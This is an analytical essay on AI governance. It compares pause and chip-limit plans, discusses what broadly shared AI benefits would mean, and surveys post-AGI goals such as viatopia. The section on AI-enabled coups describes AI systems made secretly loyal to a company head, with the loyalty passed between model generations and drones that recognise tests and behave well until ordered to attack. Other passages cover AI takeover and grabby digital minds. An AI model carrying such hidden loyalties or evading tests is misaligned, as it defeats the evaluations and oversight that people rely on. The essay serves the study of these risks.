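
A thirtyfold disadvantage in computation is large only if methods improve slowly. By rough estimates, Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 half a year later with about an eightieth of the computation. At close to that pace, a hidden project could soon match the AI systems the leaders had in 2029. It would still need further advances to reach superintelligence, but the chip limits won't hold it back much unless regulators also slow research into better methods.

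A very efficient new method would be worse. Some readers think AI that learns more like a human brain might need so little computing power that no inspector could find it. One of them assumed that simulating a brain takes a thousand trillion operations per second. At that rate, China's hidden chips could run at least hundreds of thousands of simulations at once.

The authors reply that researchers have long thought about brain-like designs without success, and that large leaps needing little computing power are rare. One of them would worry more if there were reason to expect much more effort to find such a method under Plan A. There may be such a reason, because billions of expert-level AI systems would be working on alignment from the mid-2030s, and the authors accept that this work will probably produce some better methods as a side effect.

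### Slowing something else

The rival proposals differ mainly in what they restrict. A contributor to the scenario prefers Plan A*, in which governments limit the supply of chips and let methods keep improving, though more slowly because researchers have fewer chips for experiments. The contributor thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases and would remove most of the computing power that could fuel a sudden takeoff. The contributor also thinks it would be easier to enforce, and *Additional research for Plan A* agrees.

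The drawback of Plan A* is that better methods, unlike chips, spread to hidden projects. But AI 2040 estimates a 50 percent chance of collapse and only a 10 percent chance of a successful hidden project. That favours Plan A*, although the 10 percent is low partly because Plan A holds methods back.

Plan S would halt frontier development, perhaps for more than 25 years. Kokotajlo accepts that it might be better than Plan A, but worries that the halt would end before people had used the time to become safer. If chip making continued during the halt, the race that followed would be extremely fast.

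Some readers would therefore dismantle the chip industry too, including the lithography machines that make advanced chips. One estimated that rebuilding it and training frontier models again would then take 10 to 20 years, even with an all-out effort. China's experience also suggests a long delay. According to a Reuters report cited in the discussion, Chinese engineers completed a prototype of the most advanced kind of lithography machine in 2025 after years of work, and hoped it would produce working chips by 2028. But dismantling the industry would affect nearly every use of computers, and a small hidden stock of chips would become much more valuable.

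Whether such a long halt is worthwhile depends partly on what people expect the world to be like afterwards. One supporter thinks great powers might be as friendly in a century as France and Germany are now. Another hopes to use the time to make people more intelligent, but Kokotajlo thinks doing this for the whole population would take at least 40 years, even if everything went extremely quickly.

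Another reader wants to restrict the spread of research ideas. Researchers would need security clearances, publishing an advance could be a crime, and American and Chinese officials would work inside each other's laboratories. This is nearly the opposite of Plan A's open research. The restrictions might delay a dangerous discovery, but they would make it harder for the public to judge what companies were doing. Both governments would also know about any very efficient method, and each could use it in secret.

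Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, have drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely, with no fixed end date. The researchers admit that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections could leak sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would suffer, but they think racing to build superintelligence would be even riskier.

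| Proposal | What it mainly slows | Length of delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan C | American developers | A few months | Too short for a hard alignment problem |
| Plan A | Better methods and overall capability | About 10 years | A collapse could release a huge stock of chips |
| Plan A* | The supply of chips | 15 to 30 years | Better methods reach hidden projects |
| Plan S | All frontier development | Decades | The time may go to waste |
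| Limits on research ideas | The spread of better methods | No estimate | The public can't see what developers are doing |
| MIRI's draft treaty | The path to superintelligence | Until it is safe | The leader has to give up its lead |

Plan A could also turn into an indefinite pause if alignment proved too hard. But by then the world would have billions of expert-level AI systems, which could help maintain the pause or make it far more dangerous.

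### The political will

Friedman's main objection is that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy requires. One reader of the announcement doubted that American politicians would see AI and China as parts of the same problem. Once voters were frightened, a candidate might offer something simpler, such as having the government take over the AI companies.

China might refuse as well. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in AI at about eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, industrial robots and electricity generation, so Chinese leaders may not believe they are about to lose. Mowshowitz reports the view that China would accept equality with the United States but not a permanent second place. *AI 2040: Plan A* points out that whichever country is behind has more reason to want a deal, so the United States would become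 more interested if China caught up. But both countries have to want a deal at the same time.

Another reader thought "AI 2040" confused the interests of China with those of its leaders. A deal that made ordinary Chinese people far richer might still weaken the Communist Party's hold on them. An author replied that losing the race would be even more dangerous for those leaders.

Some critics would object to the plan even if governments accepted it. Ramez Naam considers its controls authoritarian and doesn't believe in the threat that would justify them. The scenario would forbid new advanced open-weight models and limit how many chips can run AI without keeping records of what users ask. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* reports limits under which only about 0.1 percent of computing power would offer even partial protection from this record-keeping. If businesses and politicians do most of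 their thinking with AI, the government could watch all of it. One author says the plan would still work reasonably well with many more private chips and no ban on open-weight models. If so, the plan should probably drop the ban and allow far more privacy.

Mowshowitz agrees that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A, because its restrictions would be a heavy burden with no benefit. But if superintelligence is coming soon, the deal may come too late. One of the scenario's authors thinks "things look very good" if the deal begins a year before the Automated Coder, as it does in the story, but is much more worried about hidden projects if it begins once AI has automated coding.

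By November 2026 the AI Futures Project expected AI that could replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. If that is right, the president who takes office in 2029 will be too late to start the plan on schedule. In the scenario, AI makes AI research only 1.2 times as fast in 2027. METR's findings suggest AI was already making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast in October 2026, though the two measures may not be quite the same.

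The authors have also tried to speed up the politics. They published ideas for domestic regulation in August and a one-page summary for policymakers in September, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, according to Timewell.

### Testing a policy by telling a story

*Additional research for Plan A* argues that writing out a scenario exposes difficulties and contradictions that an abstract plan can hide. The dispute of 2031 is a good example, since reading the scenario's account of it led critics to notice that a decision procedure was missing.

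One reader tested the plan with a hypothetical story. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a method that makes its AI seem smarter. The American regulator has 200 employees, a quarter of whom joined because an underwater data centre was harming fish. By the time it contacts its Indian counterpart, other companies have copied the method. Months later, tests suggest that the method may make AI more likely to scheme against people, and the president has to persuade other leaders to abandon it while dealing with a war. The reader concluded that this kind of regulation couldn't slow research by more than a factor of two. The story doesn't prove that, but it gives a plausible reason to limit chips instead of regulating research.

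A scenario is worse at showing whether its starting point is likely. Ngo complained that readers can't easily tell which events in *AI 2040* are predictions and which are only hopes. Mowshowitz replied that any story has to choose one path and that the alternative is no story. *AI 2040* could at least mark which events it assumes and which follow from its models, and one of its supplements tries to do this.

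The comparison with other plans is also uneven. Plan A is detailed enough for critics to find specific faults, while Plan S is only a short sketch with an ambiguous ending. The AI Futures Project would like someone to write equally detailed scenarios for the rival plans. A scenario for Plan A* would be especially useful because it could show whether limiting chips still works when people with hidden chips keep getting better methods.

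## What it means for a takeoff to be broadly shared

A broadly shared takeoff could mean that people share access to capable AI systems, the income those systems produce, or political control over them. Whether Plan A qualifies depends on the definition, because it would pay citizens a large dividend while two governments decided what AI companies could build.

### Access, income and control

People have access if they can use AI about as capable as anyone else's. They share the income if AI makes them richer, whether through payments, investments or cheaper goods. They share control if they help decide what developers may build and what governments may do with AI, and can reverse decisions that turn out badly.

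Someone who uses a free chatbot has access to AI but owns no part of the company that makes it and has no vote on its next model. Citizens of an oil-rich monarchy may receive generous payments from a government they can't remove. Voters in a democracy with nuclear weapons have some control over the weapons but can't use them or earn anything from them.

Each kind of sharing affects the others. A government that can't be voted out can cancel a dividend. Investors who receive most of the income can spend it on lobbying. People with weak AI may struggle to check the claims of people with much better AI. Control is probably the most important of the three, because people who have it can often recover the other two. But a majority might use its control to exclude minorities or foreigners.

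The gains could also be shared widely within one country but not across the world. A dividend paid only to Americans would not help a garment worker in Bangladesh who had lost her job to a robot.

### Speed and sharing

Either speed can go with either degree of sharing, and each combination could turn out well or badly.

| Takeoff | A plausible good outcome | A plausible bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
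| Fast and narrow | One careful project stays under the law, prevents disasters and then gives up its special powers | The project's leader uses its AI to take over the country |
| Fast and shared | Several countries build AI together under rules they agreed on beforehand | Dangerous abilities spread before anyone has built defences |
| Slow and narrow | A few governments use the time to solve alignment, then widen access and control | A regime spends 20 years perfecting surveillance and replacing anyone who might resist |
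| Slow and shared | Schools, courts and legislatures adapt, and voters correct mistakes | Competition gradually pushes people out of every important decision |

Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected a slow takeoff to leave power more dispersed. Speed also affects access. If AI research ran ten times as fast as it does today, a company that released its models six months after building them would leave the public behind by five years of progress at today's pace.

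Rules that slow a takeoff often restrict who can use the best models. In November 2026, Anthropic held back the general release of new models but let its own researchers use them. This was a sensible precaution, but it also widened the gap between people inside the company and everyone else.

### Seizing power with the help of AI

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research group Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove the need for their cooperation. Over 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions, but their leaders still had to persuade people to take part.

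Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways AI could make a coup easier:

- a leader replaces people with AI systems that obey only that leader;
- a developer builds AI systems that appear to serve an institution but are secretly loyal to someone else;
- a few people keep the best AI for strategy, hacking and weapons design to themselves.

A secret loyalty could spread from one generation of AI to the next. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced most of its researchers with obedient AI systems. He orders them to make the next models secretly loyal to him, and those models pass the loyalty on to their successors. Years later, the army buys drones that run on the company's software. The army tests the drones carefully, but the software can recognise the tests and behave well until he orders the drones to attack.

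An army that hadn't bought such weapons would still be at risk. AI could design an arsenal and run the factories, so a company might build a private force without hiring anyone who could warn the authorities.

Solving alignment wouldn't remove the danger of someone using AI to seize power. A would-be dictator wants AI that does exactly what he intends, because a secretly misaligned AI might take power from him after he won it.

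The evidence for all this is still mostly theoretical. Researchers have trained models to hide their goals, but in 2025 Forethought described such deception as basic and easy to discover. Forethought also expected fewer leading projects as costs rose and AI began to speed up its own development. That hadn't clearly happened by late 2026, but a strong software feedback loop could still let one project get far ahead of the others.

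### When a country no longer needs its workers

Workers could lose much of their political power without a coup. A general strike is frightening because it stops the economy. If AI did 95 percent of the work, measured by value, a strike by every human worker would reduce the country's output by only about 5 percent.

Governments funded by oil revenue often become less accountable because they don't depend on prosperous taxpayers. Forethought suggests the same might happen to a government funded by taxes on AI companies. If so, paying people a dividend from those taxes would raise their incomes while making the government less dependent on them.

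### Who owns the machines

The owners of the AI systems and robots would receive most of the income. In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow over generations, because rich people save more and earn higher returns, unless redistribution or a shock such as a war reduces it. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) argues that he was probably wrong about the past but right about the future.

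Their reason is that capital and labour used to complement each other. In an example from *Capital in the 22nd Century*, when there are more hammers than hands to use them, each hammer becomes less valuable and each pair of hands becomes more valuable. So when rich people saved and invested, they raised other people's wages and lowered their own returns. If robots can swing the hammers, extra investment no longer has to raise wages or lower returns.

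Suppose two families have no wages and both earn 10 percent a year on their wealth. The first has $10 million and reinvests 80 percent of its earnings, so its wealth grows by 8 percent a year. The second has $100,000 and reinvests 20 percent, so its wealth grows by 2 percent. The first family starts out 100 times as rich as the second, and after 50 years it is about 1,740 times as rich, even though the second family's wealth has more than doubled. A third family with no wages and no wealth has nothing to live on unless someone gives it money.

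Trammell and Patel's argument depends on nearly complete automation. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) separates their claim that labour's share of income will fall to zero from their claim that a global, progressive tax on capital is "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality. Both claims depend on details such as how easily machines replace workers, how quickly equipment wears out and who ends up paying the tax. If people still wanted human nurses, teachers and musicians, these workers could earn a good deal in a much richer society.

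Taxing capital may discourage investment and so reduce wages, which is usually a serious drawback. That matters less if hardly anyone earns a wage. But the tax would still have to be global, or nearly so, because owners could move their data centres and factories to countries that didn't charge it.

Many poor countries have grown by combining cheap labour with foreign machinery and methods. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could eventually cost less than $1, at which point cheap labour would no longer attract many factories. In an interview with Forethought, Trammell discusses why poor countries might then stop catching up with rich ones.

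He also discusses how private ownership is already concentrating investment returns. Ordinary savers can't easily buy shares in a company before it lists on a stock exchange. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 let them buy in, but earlier investors had already received the gains from the company's first years.

### One power or several

In a February 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, the philosopher William MacAskill said that many people who worry about human extinction want power to be highly concentrated during the most dangerous period. He disagrees, but doesn't think the view is crazy. If any one actor could release a deadly virus or build a misaligned superintelligence, it might be safer to have very few actors.

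Suppose each organisation with some dangerous capability has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe with it. The yearly risk is then 0.1 percent if one organisation has the capability, about 1 percent if ten have it, and 63 percent if a thousand have it. This assumes the organisations are equally careful and nobody develops a defence, but it explains why even people who dislike concentrated power don't want everyone to be able to design a virus.

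MacAskill objects that any single ruler would probably have mistaken moral views and would be unlikely to correct them, because people tend to improve their ideas by arguing with equals. People who gain absolute power are also often much worse than average, as Stalin, Hitler and Mao were. Supporters of concentrating power can reply that a bad ruler is better than extinction, but this reply works only if the ruler makes extinction much less likely.

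There are options between a single ruler and a thousand independent organisations. MacAskill would prefer a coalition of democracies to a project run by one country, because any one democracy might become authoritarian but all of them probably wouldn't. If five countries each had an independent 20 percent chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance of all five doing so would be 0.03 percent, and the chance of at least three doing so, which would give authoritarian governments a majority, would be about 6 percent. Both figures would be higher if something like mass unemployment threatened all five democracies at once.

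The right amount of access also varies with the capability. Forethought would generally give wide access to AI that helps with strategy, so that no politician or company had a large advantage. It would give AI that finds security flaws first to the people who protect critical systems, and share it more widely after they had fixed the most important flaws. It would keep research on new weapons closed to the public, with several government bodies overseeing it. This seems better than one level of access for everything, although many capabilities are hard to separate. For example, an AI that is good at repairing software is usually good at attacking it too.

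### Losing influence without a takeover

Even if nobody seizes power or releases a virus, people might lose control of their institutions a little at a time. Kulveit and colleagues set out this possibility in 2025 and called it gradual disempowerment. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes how they expect it to happen in three areas:

- in the economy, AI replaces workers and then takes over business decisions;
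- in culture, AI produces more and more of what people read and watch, and may exploit their weaknesses;
- in politics, AI runs an efficient state that no longer needs citizens to take part.

Changes in one area can speed up changes in others. People who earn less have less political influence, which makes it harder to protect what they still earn. This can happen without any AI system planning it, and each step may look sensible. For example, two companies might both use reliable AI, but one has its managers approve every important decision while the other lets AI decide in seconds. If the second makes more money, investors will press the first to copy it, even if everyone would prefer people to stay in charge.

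Kasirzadeh (2025) proposed a related scenario in which lesser harms add up until society collapses. These harms include manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of people's rights.

Jedlička thinks both accounts include the feedback that makes each problem worse but leave out the political resistance that might stop it. He cites the historian Roland's idea that a technology opens a door, but people decide whether to go through it. People may also act on what they expect. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail, because customers withdraw their money. In the same way, the belief that an AI takeover is near could cause a political upheaval before AI is able to take over. Jedlička calls this upheaval a "social singularity".

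The calls for a slowdown in 2026 support him to some extent, since they show that societies do notice what is happening and respond.

But people need leverage to resist. Strikes and tax revolts work much better while the economy still depends on human workers. Gradual change is also harder to organise against, because there may be no single day on which people clearly lose something. Conflict could also make matters worse, since upheaval has often helped people seize power. Jedlička's criticism therefore makes gradual disempowerment less certain, but it doesn't show that resistance would come early enough or lead to anything better.

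The argument also needs a reason why nobody would remain in charge. If AI systems reliably follow instructions, then a company run by AI still answers to its owners, and an automated ministry still answers to a minister. Most people might then lose their influence while a few gained more, which would be closer to oligarchy than to rule by machines.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales treats whether AI gains power and whether people lose it as separate questions. A judge who relies on AI for research gives it some influence over the verdict, but she is still in control if she can spot and reject a poor argument. She loses that control if the reasoning becomes too complicated for her to check, or if she has too many cases to have time to read it.

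### Whether even a smooth takeoff ends badly

*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* predicts that most biological humans would die out, or have to give up much of what makes them human, within 10 to 80 years. It predicts this even if superintelligent systems are somewhat kind, developers learn useful lessons from experiments on weaker AI, and good defences stop any system that tries to take over. It also assumes that developers never fully solve alignment and that no world authority controls what AI systems do.

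The argument has four steps:

- digital minds can easily copy and change themselves;
- at least one group of them will be "grabby", meaning that it tries to take as many resources as it can;
- grabby groups will end up with more resources and more descendants than restrained ones;
- once no unclaimed resources remain in the solar system, they will take what people need to live.

Being kind at first may not help for long. The writer recalls playing Factorio, a video game about building factories on a planet with native creatures. He tried to leave the creatures alone, but the only oil he could find was under one of their colonies. He eventually found oil elsewhere, after a long delay. A player who cared less would have destroyed the colony and grown faster.

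How quickly grabby groups would win depends on how much faster they grow. Suppose that one group begins with a millionth of the resources that everyone else has. If its resources, relative to everyone else's, grow by a factor of *g* each year, it catches up after

ln(1,000,000) ÷ ln(*g*) years.

| How much faster the group grows | Years until it has as much as everyone else |
|---|---|
| 1% a year | 1,388 |
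| 10% a year | 145 |
| 50% a year | 34 |
| 100% a year | 20 |

To catch up within 80 years, the group would have to grow about 19 percent a year faster than everyone else. That is possible if restraint slows growth a lot, but nobody knows whether it would.

The calculation also assumes that nobody reacts. A group that grew 50 percent a year faster would need 17 years to go from a millionth of everyone else's resources to a thousandth. The others would vastly outnumber it throughout and could tax it, restrict it or break it up. The essay points out that a year may seem like centuries to minds that think very quickly. But the AI systems enforcing the rules could think just as quickly.

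Digital minds don't have to change as living things do, either, because they can check that a copy has exactly the same values as the original. This makes the third step less likely but doesn't rule it out, since evolution would still operate if some owners deliberately made their AI systems more aggressive.

The writer agrees that superintelligent systems could solve the problem by cooperating if they did so before the ones with decent values lost power, but he thinks this would take a permanent safeguard with almost godlike power and wisdom. Some readers were as worried by the safeguard as by the danger. One compared the task to trying to plan for electricity, nuclear weapons and the internet beside a steam engine in 1712, and feared that centralised power would lead to a permanent dictatorship. Another suggested a narrower solution, an enforceable agreement that nobody may use AI to build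 weapons or to improve AI in secret.

The narrower solution deserves more attention than the essay gives it. To stop grabby groups from winning, a society has to prevent them from hiding and from profiting by breaking the rules, but it doesn't have to control everything else. Even this could become very difficult once some of them had left the solar system. Another reader noted that if people could defend a region of space, they might lose the rest of the universe without dying out.

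A simpler version of the pessimistic argument doesn't rely on evolution. One reader observed that human empires took land and resources from weaker peoples even though their rulers had ordinary human values. A very rich society could cheaply keep everyone alive. If world output grew 200-fold, as it does in *AI 2040*, giving today's population today's average income would take half a percent of that output. But someone with power would have to want to pay, and judging by history, people without power have little reason to count on that.

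The argument is therefore a strong reason to establish lasting protections while people still have influence, but it only weakly supports predicting extinction within decades. The writer says he is very uncertain and thinks even the opening assumptions are unrealistically optimistic.

### What each remedy would share

No single remedy provides all three kinds of sharing.

| Remedy | Access | Income | Control |
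|---|---|---|---|
| Dividends | No | Yes | No |
| Public or widely held ownership | No | Yes | Some, if owners can vote |
| Common claims on new resources | No | Yes, but perhaps much later | Some, if use needs consent |
| Open weights | Yes, for people with enough chips | Indirectly | Over their own copies |
| Several rival developers | Usually | Through lower prices | Some, because rivals can check one another |
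| Checks on who commands AI | No | No | Yes |

Dividends are the simplest way to support people who can't earn a living. The main objection is that whoever pays the dividends can stop. People would depend on a government's goodwill just when it needed them less.

Ownership is harder to take away, and a public fund could buy shares in AI companies for everyone. But a fund that pays out much of its income will shrink relative to private fortunes. Suppose a fund owns 20 percent of a country's capital and earns 10 percent a year. If it pays out half of its earnings while private owners reinvest 80 percent of theirs, its share falls to about 6 percent after 50 years. To keep its share, the fund would have to pay out less or receive new money from taxes. Giving shares directly to citizens would avoid putting a large fund in the government's hands, but poorer people might sell theirs early to pay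 rent.

Common claims would apply to things that nobody owns yet. Trammell and Patel imagine the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors controlling all the galaxies. Governments could instead agree now that everyone has an equal claim to resources in space. But the agreement would be hard to enforce, and a claim to a distant star is worth little if someone else's machines arrive first and nobody can make them leave.

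Open weights would make it harder for a company or government to cut people off from AI, and users could adapt the models to their own needs. But nobody can recall a released model after discovering that it helps people make weapons. And even if everyone has the same model, people with more computing power can do more with it, since a student might run one copy while a large company runs a million.

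Several rival developers would give customers a choice and let one company's AI inspect another's. If armies bought from several suppliers, no single company could control all their weapons. Forethought warns that this protection fails if all the suppliers use the same company's AI to design their products. The main objection to rivalry is that it encourages racing, which in Gan's model is more dangerous with three laboratories than with two. If all developers had to follow the same rule on speed, a country could keep several of them with less of that danger.

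The most direct way to share control is to put checks on who commands AI. Forethought suggests that no one person should command enough military AI to stage a coup, that AI systems should refuse illegal orders, and that outside auditors should check those systems for secret loyalties. Autonomous weapons could also have an off switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. It would be hard for AI systems to tell which orders are illegal when courts and politicians disagree about the law, and commanders may not want weapons that make that decision.

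The most serious objection is that a powerful leader could remove these checks before trying to take over. Davidson and his colleagues accept this, but they think many people would seize power only if it were easy. It would also be hard for one person to remove some checks, such as a contract that lets an AI company refuse certain government uses. Legislators would need to establish the checks before AI could help much with a coup, because anyone who already controlled AI that capable could use it to block the legislation.

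## What a society after AGI should aim for

People could share AI's benefits widely and still disagree about what to do with them. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he has "no clue" what a good society with trillions of AI beings would look like. He said the companies trying to build AGI don't have a vision of one either.

A planner might be able to choose a direction for society without knowing where it should end up. The table compares four possible aims by what a planner would need to know to use each one.

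| Aim | What a planner has to know |
|---|---|
| A specified ideal society | What the best society looks like |
| Solving the most pressing problems one at a time | Which problems are worst now, and how to fix them |
| A long reflection before irreversible choices | Which choices are irreversible, and how to keep the world safe while people think |
| Viatopia | Which conditions help a society find and reach a very good future |

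### Ideal societies and one problem at a time

MacAskill argues for the last of these aims in *Viatopia*, an essay Forethought published in January 2026. He starts by rejecting the first two.

MacAskill objects to designing an ideal society because people have always been bad at it. Since Plato's *Republic*, philosophers and novelists have described perfect societies that now look dreadful. Each generation was confident in its own vision, but its descendants found the mistakes obvious. MacAskill sees no reason to think people today are any different. This is a strong argument against detailed blueprints, but a weaker one against modest ideals, since someone who only wants a world without slavery or torture runs less risk of making such mistakes than someone who designs a whole society.

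The opposite approach is to fix the worst problems one by one. Karl Popper called this "piecemeal engineering", and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls it "protopianism". MacAskill thinks it has a lot of merit, but not during the transition to superintelligence, when many huge problems will arrive at once and someone will have to rank them. For example, governments might have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to gain time for wisdom and security. Disease and recklessness are both urgent problems, and reducing one may make the other worse. A planner with no view of where society should be heading might choose whichever option brings results sooner.

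With the piecemeal approach, reformers can find out within a few years whether a reform worked, an advantage the essay doesn't discuss. Nobody gets that kind of feedback about the distant future. A sensible piecemeal planner would also treat extinction risk as urgent, and so would agree with most of what MacAskill wants. The two approaches differ mainly over decisions that aren't hurting anyone yet.

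### The long reflection

MacAskill and Ord earlier proposed a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what kind of future would be best. Its purpose is to avoid lock-in, where a state of affairs becomes practically impossible to change.

Waiting could be valuable because it gives people time to make a better choice. Suppose they have to choose between two uses for distant galaxies, only one of which is worth anything, and they have a 60 percent chance of picking the right one today. If reflection would raise that chance to 90 percent, waiting is better if it brings less than a one in three chance of losing the galaxies altogether.

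The reflection may not have to be long. MacAskill now thinks superintelligence could do so much thinking in a short time that planners shouldn't assume it will take centuries. But people would still need time to understand the results and decide whether to accept them.

### Viatopia

MacAskill's own, more general proposal is a viatopia, an intermediate society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that future turns out to be. He compares its members to lost travellers who climb to higher ground to get a better view before deciding where to go. A long reflection would be one kind of viatopia. Another might be the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which many communities pursue different ideals, anyone can leave, and no community can impose its ideal on the others.

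To work out what a viatopia needs, MacAskill borrows an idea from John Rawls, who described "primary goods" such as health and freedom of thought that rational people want whatever else they want. A society might have primary goods too. MacAskill suggests material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, the ability to gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds some conditions that would help a society steer:

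- many different futures remain possible;
- people are able and willing to reflect on their values;
- better arguments tend to win public debates;
- collective decisions help people get what they value;
- nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

In a footnote to the newsletter version, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill defines a viatopia more precisely as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible" outcome. A "best feasible" outcome is one that a very well-informed observer today would judge better than 99.99 percent of the possibilities.

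This definition doesn't quite match the list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one society has a 60 percent chance of a nearly perfect future and a 40 percent chance of extinction, while another is certain to achieve 45 percent of what is possible. The first scores about 0.6 and counts as a viatopia despite the risk of extinction, while the second scores 0.45 and doesn't. A planner also can't apply the definition without some idea of how good various futures would be, and uncertainty about that was the reason for avoiding utopias.

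MacAskill calls the list provisional and leaves the details for later essays. He doesn't say how to trade one item against another, who would make the decisions, whether AI systems would count as members of the society, or how anyone would know when to move on. One reader of the Forethought newsletter objected that there is no "we" that could agree on any of this, so hoping for consensus is itself utopian. Another wondered whether a society should stay provisional forever, in case the seemingly excellent future it chose turned out to be a narrow dead end.

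### Outcomes that nearly everyone prefers

Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, starts from what people already want. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), he recommends aiming for futures in which almost everyone is better off than today and almost nobody is worse off. He argues that AI could make such futures easier to agree on by creating vastly more to share, which would give people less reason to fight over their shares.

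Suppose two countries each have half of the world's resources, and each values every doubling of its resources equally. The table shows how many doublings each would gain or lose.

| World's total resources | Each country gets half | A country takes 90% | Its rival is left with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times today's | +0.6 | +1.4 | −1.7 |
| 1,000 times today's | +10.0 | +10.8 | +7.6 |

If resources grow by half, a country that grabs 90 percent more than doubles its gain and leaves its rival much poorer than before. If resources grow a thousandfold, grabbing 90 percent adds only about 8 percent to its gain, and its rival still ends up 200 times as rich as it is now.

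In a 2018 talk with the same title, Drexler said that greed brings risk. Suppose trying to grab 90 percent might start a war that wipes out all the gains and leaves both countries where they are today. The attempt is then worthwhile only if the chance of war is below 59 percent with the smaller growth, or below 8 percent with the thousandfold growth.

The argument is weaker for people who always want more. Even after a thousandfold increase, a country that values every additional galaxy as much as the last would still find taking 90 percent worthwhile at any chance of war below about 44 percent. Drexler also accepts that some people want status or power over others, which growth can't supply to everyone. He thinks countries could build defences strong enough that a richer neighbour wouldn't threaten them, but he leaves explaining how for another time.

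Many different futures would also pass his test. A world in which one family owned nearly everything could pass if everyone else were somewhat richer than today. Because the test is based on what people want now, it could leave out the interests of animals, future generations and digital minds.

### Criteria for judging a path

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, don't describe a destination at all. They ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change people's priorities, whatever their politics. Someone who cares a little about equality and someone who cares a lot about it might both have reason to give it more weight than they do now. The authors call this a "vector field" approach, after the maps in which arrows show which way to move from each point. They group their criteria under four headings:

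- **Efficiency:** progress is quick but safe, society avoids chaos, and someone can take drastic action if the world would otherwise destroy itself;
- **Allocation:** everyone gets some of the benefits, and wealth and power don't become needlessly concentrated;
- **Population:** nobody mistreats digital minds, and societies coordinate decisions about creating new ones;
- **Process:** decision-makers have the wisdom to think afresh when old assumptions stop working.

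The argument for sharing the benefits of superintelligence with everyone is that everyone bears its risks. A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would still die if superintelligence killed everyone, so fairness requires that she also gain if it goes well. A much richer world could support everyone with a small share of its output, so Bostrom and colleagues care more about ensuring that the powerful give something than about making them very generous. They apply the same reasoning to any cause that has some support, faces little opposition and needs few resources.

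The population criteria address a problem that other accounts tend to miss. If a thousand digital voters doubled in number every day, they would outnumber everyone on Earth in a little over three weeks. A democracy would then have to deny votes to some minds that were equivalent to people, limit who could create new minds, or let the rich buy elections by making copies.

These criteria help find faults in a plan. For instance, a dividend paid only to Americans fails the test of universal benefit. But the criteria don't provide a way to rank plans that do well on different ones, and quick progress and safety will often conflict.

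### Surviving and flourishing

A planner also has to decide how much effort to put into improving the future and how much into making sure there is one. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, treats the expected value of the future as the product of two numbers:

expected value = *S* × *F*.

*S* is the chance that we get through this century without extinction or anything else that would make the future nearly worthless. *F* is how good the future would be if we do, as a fraction of the best feasible one.

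Suppose *S* is 0.8 and *F* is 0.1. The expected value is then 0.08. Eliminating the risk of extinction would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making the future as good as possible without changing the risk would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising *F* from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as eliminating the risk of extinction. On these numbers, even guaranteed survival would leave society far from viatopia, which requires an expected value of 0.5.

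The comparison depends heavily on the inputs. The last two rows of the table use Gan's assumption that a race at full speed carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe.

| *S* | *F* | Lost by not surviving | Lost by falling short | Second loss ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 9,801 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.225 | 3 |
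| 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.525 | 0.075 | 0.14 |

So the argument depends mostly on *F* being low. MacAskill thinks a world like ours without its obvious flaws might achieve only a small fraction of what is possible. People can also make serious moral mistakes without noticing. For example, they slaughter more than 70 billion factory-farmed land animals each year, and could make a similar mistake with digital minds on a far larger scale. But in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse report that MacAskill once put *F* below 1 percent, then close to 10 percent, and now puts it between 5 and 10 percent.

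Someone with different values could reasonably choose a much higher *F*. If additional good lives matter less once there are a great many, a happy and just solar system might be close to the best possible future, even if people never reached another star. *F* might then be 0.7, and in a dangerous race survival would matter about seven times as much as improvement.

Another argument for improving the future is that a world that needs saving from extinction is probably in bad shape in other ways. In *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, a supplement to the essays, MacAskill and Trammell imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2 percent risk of extinction and an *F* of 0.19, or badly run, with a 38 percent risk and an *F* of 0.01. If someone prevents an extinction, there is a 95 percent chance that the world they saved is badly run. The average value of the futures they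 save is then 0.019, compared with a simple average of 0.1 for the two worlds.

### Whether anyone can improve the distant future

A large loss isn't a good reason to act if nobody can reduce it. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his view. To improve *F*, a planner has to make a lasting change for the better that wouldn't have happened anyway.

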